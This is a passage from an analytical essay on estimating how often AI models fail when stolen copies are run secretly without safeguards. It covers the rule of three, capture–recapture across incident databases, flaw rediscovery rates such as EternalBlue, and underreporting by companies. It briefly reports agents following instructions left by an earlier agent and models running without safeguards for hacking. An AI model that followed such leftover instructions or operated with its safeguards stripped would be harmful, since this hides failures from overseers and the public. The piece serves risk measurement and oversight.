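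Allmendinger and colleagues attribute an incident to a company that either provided or deployed the system, so this one would count as Anthropic's. That suits a study of companies' responsibilities. Anyone reusing the data to compare models' failure rates would first need to check who deployed the system.

A leak can also distort a trend. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute figures because a constant bias cancels out. If journalists always miss half of a model's failures, the change from one year to the next is still about right. But a theft introduces a new bias partway through. If the leaked reports begin in the second year, the model's apparent failure rate doubles between the two years although nothing about ordinary use has changed. If declared use was growing too, the trend would count as "escalating" under their scheme, the category for which they recommend an urgent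 response.

Investigators may also blame the wrong model, as Hugging Face's staff did when they guessed what had attacked them. A less popular model with 1 million runs a year, and the same failure rate and reporting probability as the first, would average half a report a year. If investigators add the secret operator's five reports to its record, it appears to fail eleven times as often as it does. The same five reports only doubled the estimate for the more popular model, so this kind of error does the most damage to the reputation of models that few people use.

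The original developer could help by checking whether a reported run matches anything in its logs. But the developer benefits from saying that a failure didn't happen on its service, and outsiders can't verify that claim unless someone independent sees the logs. The developer also has a reason to keep quiet, since the claim would suggest that it had lost control of its weights.

### What a test with no failures can prove

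If the secret operator will not report, assessors can test the model themselves. Suppose a developer makes 300,000 test runs and sees no failures. This result makes high failure rates implausible, though it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

If each run has a probability p of failure, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject values of p that make this probability less than 5%. When n is large, the largest remaining value of p is very close to 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three. For 300,000 runs, that is about 10 failures per million runs.

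In this example, the true failure rate in ordinary use is 1 per million, so a test of this size would show no failures about 74% of the time. The bound is correct but ten times the true rate. The secret operator's rate is 40 per million, four times the bound. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the developer learned only about runs with tasks, tools, instructions and safeguards similar to those in its test, and almost nothing about a copy that someone else uses for hacking with the safeguards removed.

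The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and that somebody notices every failure. In AISI's tests, later agents found and followed instructions that an earlier one had left, so one bad run made others more likely to go wrong. Similarly, if the developer gave the model 300 tasks a thousand times each, it would learn a lot about those tasks but much less about a task it had not tried. And if the developer's monitors catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 1 in 50,000.

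By testing its model without safeguards, a developer can discover that the model is much more dangerous that way, even if no thief ever admits to anything. At 40 failures per million runs, 75,000 runs without safeguards would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Anthropic's first search covered almost twice that many test runs. But the developer has to choose tasks and tools roughly like the thief's and read the logs carefully enough to recognise a failure.

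### What the overlap between databases can count

Another way to estimate missing events is to compare two incomplete lists. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that one database has 400 AI failures, another has 600, and 200 appear in both. The first database contains 200 of the second one's 600 entries, or one third. If it also contains one third of all failures, the total is 1,200. The two databases together list 800 different failures, so about 400 are missing from both.

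Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists works only if an incident's presence in one list doesn't make it more likely to be in the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend on news reports, so a widely reported failure tends to appear in both, while an obscure one tends to appear in neither. This inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Allmendinger and colleagues faced the same problem of shared sources when they pooled three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents, and one of their first steps was to join records that cited the same article.

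*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes an extreme form of the problem in a dataset that merges aviation accident records from many countries. Its compilers planned to compare the dataset with two worldwide accident lists and calculate how many events all three had missed, but they gave up because the dataset already included both lists. The overlap would have shown only that one computer process had read the same files. Statistical models can adjust for some dependence between separate lists, but they can't make a list independent of a dataset that contains it. The compilers also warn against treating any of their results as an estimate of accidents that no authority recorded.

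Overlap estimates can still be useful when an event can become known in several ways. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of the method to deaths at sea. It estimates that the International Organization for Migration's records include about 62% to 81% of the deaths and 53% to 72% of the fatal incidents. It also warns that some dependence between the reporting channels may remain after the statistical adjustments.

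Neither database could record a failure that damages only a secret operator's own files. The estimate from the two databases would be 1,200 whether secret operators had no such failures last year or 10,000. The method could help count secret operators' failures only when victims report them and attribute them to AI.

### How long a hidden fault can stay unknown

Other people may eventually find a fault that a secret operator has kept to itself. The best evidence on how long this takes comes from software security, where governments and criminals have long collected flaws that the software's makers don't know about.

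EternalBlue, the best-known example, was a tool the US National Security Agency built to exploit a flaw in how Windows shares files. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after it feared that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers around the world, many of which still lacked the fix. During those five years, Windows users depended on Microsoft or a well-meaning researcher to find the flaw independently.

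Two groups of researchers estimated in 2017 how often someone else finds a software flaw that has already been discovered. A RAND study of a private group's collection of secret flaws found a 5.7% chance that someone else would discover a given flaw within a year, and less than 1% within the first 90 days, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of software bugs instead and estimated that people rediscover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

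The two groups studied different kinds of flaw, which may explain much of the gap. RAND's researchers acknowledged that their collection was small and possibly unusual. In their slides for Black Hat, a security conference, they added that the percentage can change considerably with the length of time examined.

The difference matters over several years. If the yearly chance stays constant, which is a simplification, the estimates imply the following:

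| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Share found within five years | Time until others find half |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 25% | About 12 years |
| 15% | 56% | About 4 years |
| 20% | 67% | About 3 years |

These estimates are probably too low for software that many people now search for flaws with AI. Bagnall (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list, wrote that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported more than once. He was replying to a Red Hat engineer who had seen independent groups using language models report the same flaw during its embargo, when those who know about a flaw keep it secret while a fix is prepared.

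For this reason, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, now instruct people to treat any bug they found with AI as public. Several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day", according to the kernel documentation quoted by Slashdot. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools and wrote that bugs found with AI are almost by definition not secret, according to Tom's Hardware.

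Public records of software flaws are consistent with faster discovery. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined more than 300,000 of these records. In software whose bugs the researchers could date, severe ones at least ten years old came to light much faster between July and October 2026 than in the previous year, with six to eleven times as many reports each month. Outside the Linux kernel, though, the age was known for only 2% to 3% of the records. The paper also describes a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks and that attackers tried to exploit before the embargo ended.

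None of this gives a new yearly rate to replace the 2017 estimates. Bagnall's third is a rough impression of the bugs reported to one project and doesn't cover unreported ones. A secret collection might contain mainly the flaws that are hardest to find.

Experiments suggest that AI easily rediscovers some flaws and misses others. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten models files containing real flaws that AI had already discovered. Together the models found most of the flaws, but no single run did. Repeating the search turned up more flaws, and dividing the same number of attempts among different models turned up still more, because the models didn't all miss the same ones. All the models found 21 of the flaws, and none found 11 others. Most of the 21 were in JavaScript or PHP, and nine of the 11 were in C.

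The models did worse in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), which used six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview's discoveries. Although the researchers told each model which file to search, GPT-5.5 found two of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The test was small, and the gap between models can close quickly. By August, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built complete attacks on web browsers in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, according to an Anthropic comparison that Lbath and colleagues cite.

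Finding a flaw again doesn't fix it. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that researchers reported to them in bulk. For flaws that were fixed, the typical time from report to fix has hardly changed since 2016.

Somebody has to run a model in the right conditions and notice what it does to find a fault in it. Unlike ordinary software, the model has no readable line of code where a researcher or an AI could find the flaw. How long it takes someone else to discover the fault therefore depends on how much people who would report it use the model in similar ways.

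Suppose declared testers make 10,000 runs a month without safeguards, and the model fails in 40 of every million such runs. They would have an even chance of seeing a failure within about seven weeks and a 95% chance within seven and a half months. AI could shorten the wait by designing tests and reading transcripts, as Claude did in Anthropic's searches. But if nobody else runs the model without safeguards, or if everyone except the secret operator has moved to a newer version, the fault could stay unknown indefinitely.

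### Lawful operators probably hide far more failures

A risk assessor might object that thieves don't deserve this much attention, since none has been discovered and lawful companies also leave many failures unreported. In the worked example, the declared operators don't report 5 of their 10 failures. A secret operator with the same failure rate hides a tenth as many failures as they do, and it would hide more than they do only if its copy of the model failed more than ten times as often as theirs.

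The objection is stronger at more realistic amounts of use. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. If declared operators made that many runs, with the same invented failure rate and half the failures reported, about 240 failures would be missing from the record. The secret operator's 20 missing failures would add less than a tenth to that.

The evidence also suggests that companies seldom make formal reports. Allmendinger and colleagues found 1,901 incidents for which they could check a company's filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before and after the event. The companies had reported 33 of them (1.7%) in those filings. That share is not the reporting probability in the formula, because all 1,901 incidents were already public and some companies may have confirmed them elsewhere. The sample also leaves out companies that did not file with the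 SEC, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, the public learns very little about AI failures from these filings. Mengesha and colleagues add that most of the world's AI use falls outside any reporting law.

The objection is right about numbers, and someone who wants a better estimate of ordinary risk should start with lawful operators, who are also easier to persuade. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers pool what they learn from customers' AI incidents and require a technical investigation before settling a large claim. A freight company that wanted compensation for its deleted orders would then have to explain what its agent had done. This wouldn't work on someone running a stolen model, because a thief can't insure it.

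Better reporting of ordinary use would not show how often the model fails in the harsher setting. If the reporting probability in the example rose from 50% to 90%, there would be 9 public reports instead of 5, and the estimate of 1 per million would be more reliable. But readers of those reports still wouldn't learn that the model fails 40 times as often without safeguards.

Lawful operators could supply some of that information, because developers, approved partners and users of open-weight models also sometimes run models without the usual safeguards. If they published these failures along with the number of runs, as Anthropic did with its 141,006 test runs, others could estimate the failure rate without safeguards even if secret operators reported nothing. The estimate would still leave out any faults that a secret operator had introduced by retraining its copy.
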